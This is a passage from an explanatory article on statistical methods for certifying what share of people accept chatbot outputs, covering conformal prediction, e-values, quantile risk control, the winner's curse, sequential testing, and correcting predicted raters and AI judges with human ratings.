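If the observations are exchangeable, *E* has an expected value of 1, because each of the *n* + 1 people has the same expected ratio and the ratios add up to *n* + 1. By Markov's inequality, *E* has at most a 10 percent chance of being 10 or more. With ten ratings per output, the developer calculates ten e-values and averages them. This average also has an expected value of 1, however the e-values depend on each other, so the full 1 − α guarantee still holds.

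The drawback of the e-value method is that it gives a lower floor than the rank method. Suppose 99 calibration ratings have an average dissatisfaction of 5 points. A new person's *E* stays below 10 as long as their dissatisfaction is below 55, so the method guarantees only that they score the output above 45. If the tenth-highest dissatisfaction among the 99 were 15, the rank method would give a floor of 85. Once average dissatisfaction exceeds about 9 points, the e-value method no longer rules out any score.

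Gauthier and colleagues found a similar loss in an experiment with 857 images that people had labelled inconsistently. They aimed for 70 percent coverage and got about 90 percent with e-values, but the lists of possible labels were longer. Averaged p-values gave about 70 percent, although the theory guaranteed only 40 percent. Gauthier and colleagues say that why averaged p-values perform this well is an open problem.

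*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) proves a full 1 − α guarantee for repeated measurements of the same item, which applies here if raters are chosen at random. Suppose a developer has ten ratings for each of 99 outputs, and a new output also has ten, of which the developer will see one. That one is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 ratings, so it has a 10 percent chance of being among the worst 100. The developer doesn't know the new output's ratings, so it assumes that all ten are among the worst 100 and excludes only the worst 90 of the 990 it has. This gives the same cut-off as averaging p-values. A developer who draws new random raters for every output can therefore use all its ratings and keep the 90 percent guarantee without e-values.

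*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) credits Dobriban and Yu with a more general framework that also covers partly observed groups, such as an output that a few people have already rated. Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, applied Stutz and colleagues' method to images of galaxies and concluded that the difficulty of collecting many labels per image severely limits the method. Acceptance ratings are easier to collect because they don't require specialists.

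### How unhappy are the unhappiest people?

Suppose the acceptance line is a score of 60, and 90 percent of people accept each of two replies. The people who reject the first reply score it 55, and those who reject the second score it 0. The average dissatisfaction among the unhappiest tenth, called the conditional value at risk, is 45 points for the first reply and 100 for the second. A related measure, the value at risk, is the level of dissatisfaction that 90 percent of people don't exceed.

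*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) bounds both measures, and others like them, with one calculation. For a single reply, the developer sorts its raters' dissatisfaction from lowest to highest. The share of the population that is no more dissatisfied than, say, the fifth rater is unknown, but if there are no ties, it behaves like the fifth-lowest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of opinion. The developer can therefore calculate lower limits for all *n* shares that hold together with 95 percent confidence. It then calculates the risk measure for the worst distribution that the limits allow. If the developer is interested in only one percentile, it needs only one of the limits, and the calculation reduces to Wilks's method.

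Because the limits all hold at once, an auditor can choose a different percentile after seeing the results. The simplest such limits use the same margin everywhere. With 150 raters, the developer can be 95 percent confident that, for every possible acceptance line at once, the true acceptance share is no more than 10 points below the observed one. The developer could then choose the line after seeing the ratings without invalidating the statistics, though a reader should still ask whether meeting a low line really means acceptance.

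This flexibility makes the bounds looser. Snell and colleagues tested them on a model that lists the objects in a photograph, with losses between 0 and 1. For one percentile of the loss, the actual value was about 0.13. The flexible method gave a bound of 0.179, and a method aimed at that percentile alone gave 0.166. For the average loss in the worst tenth of cases, their best bound was 0.419, about twice the actual value of 0.207.

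### The occupancy method

Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, tightened these bounds by counting the ways new losses could fall among the calibration losses. The sorted calibration losses divide the scale into *n* + 1 bins. If the new losses come independently from the same distribution and there are no ties, every possible set of bin counts is equally likely. For example, two calibration losses create three bins, and two new losses can produce six sets of counts, each with probability 1/6.

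For every arrangement, the method moves each new loss to the top of its bin and calculates the resulting risk. The bound is the 95th percentile of these risks. When there are too many arrangements to list, the method samples them at random.

The method gives a guarantee about a batch of new cases of a stated size, so it applies to groups between the next person and the whole population. The same counting gives the chance that at least 90 percent of a new group would have scores at or above the lowest of nine raters' scores.

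| New group | Chance that at least 90% reach the floor |
|---|---|
| The next person | 90% |
| The next 10 people | 74% |
| The next 100 people | 63% |
| The whole population | 61% |

Shi and colleagues tested the method on tasks that include listing objects in photographs, where a longer list misses fewer objects but is less useful. They used 200 calibration cases and 500 new ones, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The earlier bounds were so conservative that they kept the risk below its limit every time. The occupancy method did so in 90 to 96 percent of repetitions in the image and text experiments. For photographs, with risk measured as the average loss over a range of high percentiles, the occupancy method reduced the gap between the actual risk and the limit from 0.309 to 0.066, and the average list from 5.1 objects to 3.1.

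To choose a system's settings in this way, Shi and colleagues also assume that the loss never rises as the settings become more cautious. This holds when the loss measures missed objects, but it may fail for a chatbot, because more caution may please some raters and annoy others. A developer who only wants to measure a finished chatbot doesn't need this assumption.

### How rater panels break the assumptions

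All these methods assume that the new case resembles the calibration data. Panels of raters can break this assumption in several ways.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The next person comes from the same population as the raters | The raters volunteered for surveys, and most users would not |
| The next person is as new to the outputs as the raters were | One panel rated everything, so the floors reflect that panel's taste |
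| The next output resembles the calibration outputs | The developer calibrated on short factual replies, and users ask for political essays |
| The order of the ratings doesn't matter | Raters become stricter during a session or see earlier scores |
| Opinion stays the same | A scandal about school vouchers breaks after the study |

Sharing raters across outputs is the easiest of these failures to overlook. If the same ten people rate all 99 calibration outputs, the guarantee covers the next output only as judged by one of those ten. Neither averaged p-values nor e-values can extend it to new raters.

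A developer can allow for an unrepresentative panel by assuming a limit on how unrepresentative it is. Suppose no kind of person is under-represented by more than a factor of 2.5, the figure assumed earlier for the voucher certificate. The chance that the next person's score falls below the lowest of *n* scores is then at most 2.5/(*n* + 1), so a 90 percent guarantee needs 24 raters instead of 9. A certificate under the same assumption needs 74 raters instead of 29. When the outputs change between calibration and use, Stutz and colleagues suggest adapting existing methods that give more weight to calibration cases resembling the new ones. This requires the developer to know how the outputs have changed.

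The developer can detect some of these failures from ratings collected after launch. Suppose 100 calibration ratings average 80 and 50 new ones average 74. The developer can mix all 150, split them at random into groups of 100 and 50, and repeat this 999 times. If the group averages differ by at least 6 points in 12 of the random splits, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1.3 percent, which is good evidence that the ratings are no longer exchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the test needs the extra 1 in both numbers to be valid. A large p-value is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a sample of 50 can easily miss a change in how a small group reacts, and such a change can be enough to make a 90 percent claim fail.

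## Certifying outputs that were selected for acceptance

So far, we have assumed that the developer chose the voucher reply before anyone rated it. But the developer might have the chatbot write many versions, show each one to some raters and publish the one they like best. If it uses the same raters' answers to certify that reply, the 29-rater test no longer keeps the risk of a false certificate below 5 percent.

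Suppose there are 100 versions, 85 percent of adults would accept each one, and each version has its own panel of 29 random adults. A given version passes with probability 0.85²⁹, or 0.9 percent. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.85²⁹)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 59 percent.

More often than not, the developer finds a reply that passes the test, and the 90 percent claim about that reply is always false. Each test worked as intended, but the developer ran 100 of them and reported only the best result. The raw percentages are just as misleading. In more than 99 percent of such studies, at least 28 of 29 raters accept the best version, so the developer would report an acceptance rate of 97 percent or more for a reply that 85 percent of people accept.

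Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it also affects AI leaderboards. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size by repeatedly resampling a benchmark's tasks, re-ranking the models and measuring how much luck contributed to the winner's score. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the top score of 79.2 percent was about 0.9 points too high. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Correcting the winner's score makes it more accurate on average, but doesn't limit the chance of certifying a false claim.

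### A fresh panel for the winner

The simplest remedy is to treat the first ratings as a pilot, use them to pick a winner, and have 29 new adults rate it. The ordinary test then applies, because the developer chose the winner before the new ratings came in. In the example, this lowers the risk of a false certificate from 59 percent to 0.9 percent.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar separation for developers who search for the best prompt. The developer freezes a shortlist of prompts, then scores it on tasks not used in the search. To use those tasks efficiently, the paper splits them many times, using one part to weight the shortlisted prompts and the other to score the result. Its confidence intervals are approximate and apply to average scores, so they can't replace the exact test for a 90 percent claim.

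The developer gets only one attempt with a fresh panel. If the winner fails and the developer tests the runner-up with 29 new raters, the total risk can reach almost 10 percent. A developer who wants two attempts should plan for them by allowing a 2.5 percent risk for each, which requires 36 unanimous raters per attempt.

### Correcting for every candidate

The developer can instead make each of the 100 tests stricter. The chance that at least one false claim passes is at most the sum of the separate chances, so allowing each test a risk of 0.05/100 (the Bonferroni correction) keeps the total at or below 5 percent. Each version then needs enough raters, n, that 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.0005.

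| Versions tested | Unanimous raters needed for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29 |
| 10 | 51 |
| 100 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 94 |

The correction works even if the tests are related, so the same 73 people could rate all 100 versions. Either way, the study needs 7,300 ratings.

Testing the selected version on a fresh panel often takes fewer ratings. Suppose 5 of the 100 versions are each acceptable to 99 percent of people, and the other 95 are each acceptable to 85 percent. The Bonferroni design, with a separate panel of 73 for each version, takes 7,300 ratings and has a 96 percent chance of passing at least one of the five good versions. The developer could instead show each version to 50 people, pick the one with the fewest rejections and test it on 61 new people, allowing two rejections. This takes 5,061 ratings and has about a 97 percent chance of success, but it certifies only one version, while the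 Bonferroni design certifies 2.4 on average.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns this approach into a general method for choosing a model's settings. For each candidate setting, the developer calculates a p-value for the hypothesis that the setting fails the requirement. For acceptance, this is the chance of seeing as few rejections as were observed, or fewer, if exactly 90 percent of people accept. The developer then applies a correction that limits the chance of even one false pass, and certifies the candidates that still pass, if any. It can choose any of these, even using the same data, because the guarantee covers all of them at once.

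Bonferroni is inefficient when there are many candidates, so Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed-sequence testing. The developer orders the candidates before seeing the test data, perhaps by pilot score, and tests each at the full 5 percent level until one fails. Each candidate can pass with only 29 unanimous raters, however long the list is. A false certificate is possible only if the first unacceptable version in the list passes, which happens less than 5 percent of the time. The drawback is that if the first version fails, the study ends with nothing certified. In a more flexible variant, the developer divides the 5 percent among several candidates and, when one passes, reassigns its share to others named in advance.

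The same reasoning gives lower bounds that hold for all candidates together. If the developer calculates an exact bound for each of 100 versions with a 0.05 percent risk of error, all 100 bounds are correct with at least 95 percent confidence, so the developer can quote any of them. A version that all 29 of its raters accept supports a claim of at least 77 percent acceptance.

### Prompt Risk Control

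Developers often select a system prompt, the standing instruction a chatbot receives before every conversation, rather than a single reply. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) extends the learn-then-test approach to this choice. The method calculates an upper bound on the risk of each candidate prompt and keeps the prompts whose bounds are below a limit. When the risk concerns the worst replies, it calculates the bound with quantile risk control.

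In one experiment, Zollo and colleagues compared 20 prompts on 3,500 user queries. They required that at least 92.5 percent of replies score no more than 0.05 for toxicity, with 95 percent confidence, and then looked for the most helpful prompt that met this requirement. On new queries, the prompt with the highest average helpfulness overall broke the toxicity limit, while the most helpful prompt that had passed stayed within it. The method can reject every prompt, in which case they suggest improving the model before deploying it.

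Software scored the toxicity, so the 92.5 percent is a share of replies, not of people. A developer could instead show each reply to one random person and use that person's rating in place of the toxicity score. This would give a bound on the average acceptance rate under each prompt, not a two-level claim.

### Learning a region of agreement

Bonferroni can't handle infinitely many candidates, but some infinite families are simple enough for a uniform guarantee, one that covers every member at once. Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) study an example in *Probably Approximately Consensus*. They place statements on a line, such as one running from unrestricted AI development to a permanent ban on some of it. Each of *n* voters has an interval on the line and approves exactly the statements inside it. A statement's net agreement is the number of voters who approve it minus the number who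 don't. They aim to find the interval with the highest total net agreement, counting common statements more heavily than rare ones.

The algorithm takes a random sample of *m* statements, learns which voters approve each one, and finds the unbroken run of statements with the highest total. There are infinitely many intervals, but they can select only *m*(*m* + 1)/2 + 1 different sets from *m* statements, since an interval that contains two statements also contains everything between them. This limit makes a uniform guarantee possible. Blair and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate for every interval is within ε of its true value if

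*m* ≥ (32*n*²/ε²) × [2 ln(32e*n*/ε) + ln(12e) + ln(1/δ)],

where e is about 2.718. The interval that looks best is then within 2ε of the best possible.

The theorem's sample size is very conservative. With 100 voters and both ε and δ at 0.01, the formula requires about 113 billion statements. In simulations with these values, Blair and colleagues sampled at most about 138,000 and still usually found a nearly optimal interval. Results quickly got worse when only some of the 100 voters judged each statement. Asking every voter about a few well-chosen statements worked much better. Each voter approves a single interval, so repeatedly halving the range locates its ends. With 100,000 statements, this took slightly more than 30 questions per voter. All the voters were simulated, and real people's opinions may not form neat intervals.

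A region learned this way doesn't support a 90 percent claim. A statement that 55 of 100 voters approve has a net agreement of +10, so including it improves the total even though 45 voters don't approve it. The theorem also treats the voters as fixed and allows only for chance in which statements the algorithm sees, so it guarantees nothing about anyone else. A developer could use the method to find promising replies and then certify them with new raters.

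### Stopping when the answers look good

A developer can also select a favorable time to stop collecting answers. Extending a failed sample of 29 raters to 46 raises the risk of a false certificate to about 7 percent. If the developer instead checks after every answer and stops as soon as the exact test passes, the risk reaches about 12 percent by the 103rd rater. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) warns that a researcher who keeps checking against a fixed threshold will eventually get the desired result even when it is false.

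An e-process allows the developer to check as often as it likes. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains the idea as a bet against a hypothesis, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that at most 90 percent of people accept the reply. The developer starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the share is 99 percent. Under the standard formula, which *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) sets out, each acceptance multiplies the money by 0.99/0.9 = 1.1, and each rejection multiplies it by 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. If the true share is *p*, the average multiplier is

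1.1*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = *p* + 0.1,

which is at most 1 when *p* is at most 0.9. The developer therefore can't expect to make money when the hypothesis is true. By Ville's inequality, which Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, make central to their account, the money then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can certify the reply as soon as it does.

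| Rejections | Raters needed if the number is fixed in advance | Raters needed with the e-process |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 32 |
| 1 | 46 | 57 |
| 2 | 61 | 82 |

The test needs the extra raters because it allows the developer to stop at any time. Betting on 99 percent is a guess, and a bad guess makes the test weaker but not invalid. If 95 percent of people accept the reply, this bet tends to lose money even though the claim is true. Betting on 95 percent would work better in that case, but even a unanimous panel would need 56 raters. The developer can also split its starting money between the two bets if it does so before seeing any answers.

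Betting on 100 percent reproduces the zero-rejection rule. The money passes 20 at the 29th acceptance, but a single rejection reduces it to zero for good. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it.

To get a confidence sequence, the developer makes a similar bet against every possible acceptance share and rules out each share whose bet reaches 20. The lowest remaining share is a lower bound on the true share, and with 95 percent confidence the bounds after every answer are all correct. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is reliable only at a sample size fixed in advance. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) applies these methods to survey experiments in which people choose between profiles, such as political candidates.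 Compared with fixed-size designs, the methods often had more than a 50 percent chance of stopping early and saved over 25 percent of the sample on average.

Stopping early doesn't solve the problem of choosing among 100 versions. If the developer runs one e-process per version, each must reach 2,000 instead of 20, which takes 80 unanimous raters.

### Optimising against a panel

The 100 versions in the first example existed before anyone rated them. Letting each round of ratings shape the next version is riskier. If the same 29 people keep rating new drafts, the drafts come to fit those people's tastes, and unanimous acceptance stops being evidence about anyone else. A Bonferroni correction for the number of drafts doesn't fix this, because the later drafts depend on the panel's earlier answers.

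*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect with test questions instead of raters. In each round, a language model rewrote its own instructions four times, and the best rewrite replaced the current version if it scored higher. When every round used the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, most rewrites made the instructions worse, but some still scored higher by luck.

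The same danger arises when optimising against a learned acceptance score, which is a model's prediction of how people would rate a reply. Suppose 85 percent of people accept each of 100 replies, and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest prediction will typically be around 97 or 98 percent. Searching through more replies finds larger errors, and scoring the replies again with the same model doesn't reveal them.

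The developer should therefore reserve some raters whose answers never influence the system. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the bias in the measured improvement on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. An error that large is too large to support a 90 percent claim, so the reserved panel has to be large enough for the exact test. A developer that uses the panel's answers to improve the system needs a new panel for the next certificate.

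### When a certificate expires

A certificate for one fixed text remains valid after a model update because the text stays the same. A two-level certificate covers the replies that a particular system gives to a particular mix of questions, so a model update invalidates it. Zollo and colleagues state similar conditions for their guarantee. The model and the setting that controls its randomness must stay the same, and new queries must resemble the ones in the test.

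They also tried breaking the last condition. They calculated an upper bound of 0.00078 on median toxicity from ordinary queries, then switched to queries that people had written to provoke harmful replies. Median toxicity rose to 0.00083, which exceeded the bound. A corrected bound, which gave more weight to ordinary queries that resembled the new ones, was 0.01541. It held, but it was almost 19 times the actual median. The correction needs a sample of the new queries and assumes that a given query still leads to equally toxic replies, so it can't account for a new model or, if used for acceptance, a change in public opinion.

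Even a certificate for a fixed text can become invalid if opinion changes. The voucher certificate allowed for a rejection rate of about 9 percent, so if just over 1 percent of adults switched from accepting the reply to rejecting it, the study would no longer support the claim.

The developer can watch for such changes by asking a few random people each week and betting in the opposite direction. To bet that acceptance has fallen to 80 percent, it multiplies its money by 0.8/0.9 for each acceptance and by 0.2/0.1 = 2 for each rejection, and raises an alarm if the money reaches 20 times its starting amount. As long as at least 90 percent of people accept the reply, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent. If acceptance drops to 80 percent right at the start, the alarm takes roughly 70 answers on average. A long period of high acceptance leaves little money to bet with,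 so the developer should restart the bet regularly, although this leads to more false alarms.

| Trigger | Certificates affected | What to re-test |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, system prompt or randomness setting | Those about the system | New outputs, before release |
| Users start asking different questions | Those about the system | Outputs for a sample of recent questions |
| The target population changes, for example because new groups start using the chatbot | All | Old or new outputs, with raters from the new population |
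| A major event on the topic, or an alarm from monitoring | All that cover the topic | The same outputs, with new raters |
| The expiry date passes | All | Whatever the certificate covers, with new raters |

The expiry date is necessary because weekly monitoring can miss a small decline. The developer should also decide in advance what happens if a re-test fails. If the developer can repeat the test until the reply passes, one that just under 90 percent of people accept has a 38 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts with 29 raters each.

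Re-testing can cost less when a developer only needs to know whether an update is an improvement. Suppose the developer chose its current model because it scored best on a set of test questions. That score is probably inflated. Chen and Li (2026) point out in *When the Winner's Curse Protects* that the inflation makes the update look worse by comparison, and so protects against false claims of improvement. The usual advice is to compare the two models on new questions, but reusing the old ones saves money because the developer already has the current model's answers, so 256 new evaluations give 256 comparisons instead of 128.

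Chen and Li prove that the risk of approving an update that is no better stays below 5 percent, provided the developer fixed the method for producing the update without looking at the questions used to test it. Like any comparison of two systems, this test doesn't show that either one meets a 90 percent threshold. A developer who wants to renew the certificate has to test the new version against the threshold, with raters who had no part in choosing that version.

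## Predicted raters and simulated respondents

A developer can hire 29 raters to judge one reply about school vouchers. But a chatbot may write a million replies a day, and having 29 people rate each one would take 29 million judgements, or about 240,000 hours of work at 30 seconds per judgement. Developers therefore want models that predict how people would judge an output.

| Kind of prediction | What the model works from | What it predicts |
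|---|---|---|
| Model of known raters | Each rater's past judgements | How the same people would judge a new output |
| Vote inference | A few votes from each participant | The participants' missing votes |
| Simulated respondent | A description of a person (a persona), given to a language model | How someone like that would answer |
| AI judge | Instructions, and sometimes examples | One verdict per output |

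Vote inference and models of known raters both start from real judgements by particular people, whereas a simulated respondent may not correspond to any real person. An AI judge's single verdict doesn't show how many people would disagree with it.

### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) modelled individual raters of social media comments. The data came from 17,280 people who scored the toxicity of 107,620 comments from 0 to 4. Each person scored at least 20 comments, and five people scored each comment. If a score of 1 or more counts as toxic, two people who scored the same comment disagreed 36 percent of the time.

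The method has four steps.

1. A model predicts the score that each rater would give a new comment. It combines a language model, which represents the text, with a recommender system like those that predict which films a viewer will enjoy. The recommender learns about each rater individually and about groups, such as people of one gender or political affiliation.
2. The developer decides who should sit on a jury of twelve, for example six women and six men, or four Black jurors and eight others.
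3. The program draws 100 juries at random that fit this description and averages the twelve predicted scores in each.
4. The median of the 100 averages is the verdict. The spread of the averages shows how much depends on which jurors were drawn.

Modelling individual raters made the predictions much more accurate. On comments not used in training, jury learning's prediction of a person's score was off by 0.61 points on average. The average error was 0.90 for a standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment, and 0.81 for a version of the jury learning model given only each rater's groups. The standard classifier did worst for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12, and jury learning reduced this to 0.65. Gordon and colleagues also compared predicted and actual averages for 550 groups of ten raters. The average error was 0.27 points for jury learning and 0.41 for the standard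 classifier.

Moderators of online communities then chose juries. The 16 juries analysed had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool of raters would have supplied. On average, these juries reversed 13.6 percent of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided people more than usual.

A jury's verdict differs from an acceptance share, however. If ten jurors score a comment 0 and two score it 4, the average is 0.67 and the comment counts as non-toxic, although 17 percent of the jury finds it extremely toxic. To estimate an acceptance share, the developer should average people's predicted probabilities of accepting the output, rather than average their scores or count their most likely answers. If each of 100 people has an 85 percent chance of accepting a reply, the most likely answer is "accept" for all of them, so counting those answers would give a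 share of 100 percent instead of 85.

Drawing more juries doesn't make the predictions more accurate, because every jury relies on the same model. Gordon and colleagues note that the median protects against mistakes about a few jurors but does less against errors that affect most of them.

### Filling in missing votes

Vote inference is useful when people have written more statements than anyone could read. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) used it with more than 100 civil society peacebuilders between April and July 2024. The participants were Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza.

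Participants answered questions in their own words and voted on a sample of other people's statements. An algorithm then predicted the missing votes from the existing ones, so that every participant had a real or predicted vote on every statement. The researchers used both kinds of vote to calculate each group's agreement with each statement, and looked for statements with high agreement in every group.

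A group's predicted agreement can be wrong, and one wrong prediction is enough to exclude a good statement. The researchers therefore made a second list with a method from Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that adds context to posts. That method codes agreement as 1 and disagreement as −1, and approximates the vote of person *p* on statement *s* as

μ + *iₚ* + *iₛ* + *fₚfₛ*.

Here μ is the general tendency to agree, *iₚ* is the person's own tendency to agree, and *iₛ* is the statement's appeal regardless of side. The product *fₚfₛ* multiplies the person's lean by the statement's lean, so it is positive when both lean the same way. Suppose the first three terms add up to 0.7 and the statement's lean is 0.6. Someone with a lean of −0.5 then has a predicted vote of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so they would probably agree despite leaning the other way. If the statement's lean were 1.6,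 the same person's predicted vote would be 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1. The researchers chose statements with a high *iₛ* and little lean.

GPT-4 models merged and rewrote the chosen statements, and local language experts reviewed the results. Finally, the researchers asked all participants to vote on every rewritten statement and used no predicted votes at this stage. About 120 people took part in the joint phase. Five demands to world leaders each won at least 90 percent agreement on every side, and all ten published statements won at least 84 percent.

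The human vote was necessary because nobody had yet voted on the final wording. It also guarded against choosing statements that scored well only because the algorithm had overestimated their support. But the voters had helped shape the statements, so the result describes these participants, not a new sample of peacebuilders. Konya and colleagues also warn against reading it as the opinion of Israelis and Palestinians in general.

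### Prediction-powered inference

Instead of replacing predictions with human votes, a developer can use a smaller number of human votes to correct them. This method is called prediction-powered inference. For the voucher reply, let *A* be 1 if a person would accept it and 0 if not, and let *F* be a model's prediction of *A* for the same person. For everyone in the population,

*A* = *F* + (*A* − *F*).

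The acceptance share, which is the average of *A*, therefore equals the average prediction plus the average of *A* − *F*. The developer can estimate the average prediction from a large random sample of *N* people who haven't rated the reply. It can estimate the correction from a smaller random sample of *n* people who have:

estimated share = (1/*N*) Σ*F* + (1/*n*) Σ(*A* − *F*).

This estimate is unbiased however poor the model is. If the model overestimates acceptance by 10 points, the average prediction is 10 points too high and the correction subtracts 10 points on average. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for the variance, which amounts to

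Var(*F*)/*N* + Var(*A* − *F*)/*n*.

With many predictions, the first term is tiny, so the precision depends on how often the model is wrong and how many people check it.

Suppose a model uses people's age, education and answers to an earlier survey to predict whether they would accept the reply. It predicts that 96.5 percent of 100,000 random adults would accept it. Another 1,000 random adults supply the same information and also rate the reply.

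| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to accept | 900 | 60 |
| Predicted to reject | 10 | 30 |

Among these 1,000 people, the model predicted 960 acceptances and there were 910. The correction is −5 points, so the estimated share is 91.5 percent. Chen and colleagues also describe a version that gives the predictions a weight λ:

estimated share = (1/*n*) Σ*A* + λ × (average *F* in the large sample − average *F* in the small one).

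A weight of 0 leaves out the model, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. A weight of about 0.68 gives the most precise estimate here. The lower bounds below have about 95 percent confidence.

| Method | Estimated share | Standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 96.5% | 0.06 points | 96.4% |
| Human ratings alone | 91.0% | 0.90 points | 89.5% |
| Predictions with correction | 91.5% | 0.82 points | 90.1% |
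| Weighted predictions with correction | 91.3% | 0.80 points | 90.0% |

The uncorrected predictions look by far the most precise, but they are about 5 points too high. The correction removes this bias and leaves a slightly smaller error than the human ratings alone. The bounds rely on a normal approximation, so passing by a tenth of a point is not enough to certify the claim.

The gain is small even though the model was right about 93 percent of the 1,000 people. Predicting that everyone would accept would have been right 91 percent of the time. What counts is how well the model picks out the few who reject, which the correlation ρ between predictions and human answers measures. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the effective number of human ratings as

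*n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*)),

where *N* is now the total number of cases, including those with human ratings. In the example, ρ² is 0.22, so the 1,000 ratings are worth about 1,280. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not bothering with predictions if it is below 0.2.

If a model makes the same prediction for everyone, *F* cancels out of the formula and only the human average remains. An AI judge that gives an output a single verdict therefore can't reduce the number of raters needed to certify that output. A model can reduce that number only if it predicts which people would accept the output.

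A small panel can also make the estimated error too small. If 29 people all accept a reply, as the model predicted, the correction and its estimated error are both zero, as if the model were known to be perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases to the data, one in which the model wrongly predicts acceptance and one in which it wrongly predicts rejection. For a certificate, the exact test on the human answers is safer.

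### Why a correct average does not certify each output

The same formula can estimate a system's average acceptance rate, with outputs in place of people. Suppose a model predicts that 95 percent of people would accept each of 100,000 outputs. The developer shows each of 1,000 of these outputs to one random person, and 900 accept. The correction is −5 points, so the estimated average is 90 percent.

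Subtracting 5 points from every prediction corrects the average but may not correct the predictions for individual outputs. In the even system described earlier, every output has an acceptance share of 90 percent, so the corrected predictions are right. In the uneven system, every share is either 100 or 50 percent, so a corrected prediction of 90 percent is wrong for every output.

A two-level claim requires an estimate of the fraction of outputs that pass. Prediction-powered inference could in principle provide one, but the developer would need a panel for each human-rated output to find out whether it really passes.

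### Correcting an AI judge

An AI judge can greatly reduce the human work needed to estimate averages over many outputs, provided the developer properly corrects for its errors. The Rogan-Gladen correction, used earlier for raters' mistakes, also works for a judge with known error rates. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this correction in large samples.

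Suppose the average acceptance rate is 90 percent, and the judge is right about 90 percent of both the accepted and the rejected outputs. It assesses 10,000 outputs alone and another 500 that people have also rated. Chen and colleagues' formulas give these standard errors:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 1.34 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.74 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.42 points |
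| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 1.06 points |

A judge that is right nine times in ten makes the estimate less precise unless the developer weights its verdicts. With the best weight, the 500 human ratings and the judge's verdicts together give an estimate as precise as about 800 human ratings would give alone.

Reusing a judge's error rates from one version of a chatbot for later versions can also bias the estimated acceptance rate. Suppose the rates above come from the old version. The new version's outputs are more persuasive, so the judge now accepts half of the outputs that people would reject. If people accept 80 percent of the new outputs, the judge accepts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82 percent. The Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates gives (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8, or 90 percent, which is 10 percentage points too high.

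Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large changes of this kind when judges graded answers to exam questions. The study scores a judge by adding the shares of correct and wrong answers it recognises, then subtracting 1. Guessing scores 0 and perfect judgement scores 1. For biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from one small model and only 0.09 on answers from another. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to the confident conclusion that the worse model was better. A new chatbot version therefore needs a new human-rated sample, even if the judge stays the same.

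Arawjo's simulations show that skipping the correction can be a mistake even when the judge and human raters agree closely, though researchers often report high agreement as a reason to skip it. For scores on a rating scale, uncorrected tests were most likely to find nonexistent differences when agreement was about 0.8 to 0.9, which researchers call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a very consistent judge produces little random noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant.

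In one of Arawjo's examples with artificial data, the judge favours long answers and a developer tests a feature that makes answers shorter. The raw scores show no difference between the versions. After a correction based on 15 human-rated items per version, the version with the feature scores 1.43 points higher out of 25. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per version, chosen at random and kept separate from any data used to tune the judge. That many labels make the correction reasonably stable, but testing a claim about 90 percent acceptance usually requires many more.

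### How many people is a language model worth?

Simulated respondents cost so little that a developer could ask a million of them. More answers make the estimate more precise, but it estimates the share of simulated respondents who accept, not the share of people. Suppose 88 percent of people would accept a reply and 95 percent of simulated respondents do. With 37 simulated answers, the usual margin of error is 7 points, which is just wide enough to include the true share. With 1,000 answers, the margin is 1.4 points, and the developer would confidently publish the false claim that at least 90 percent of people accept the reply.

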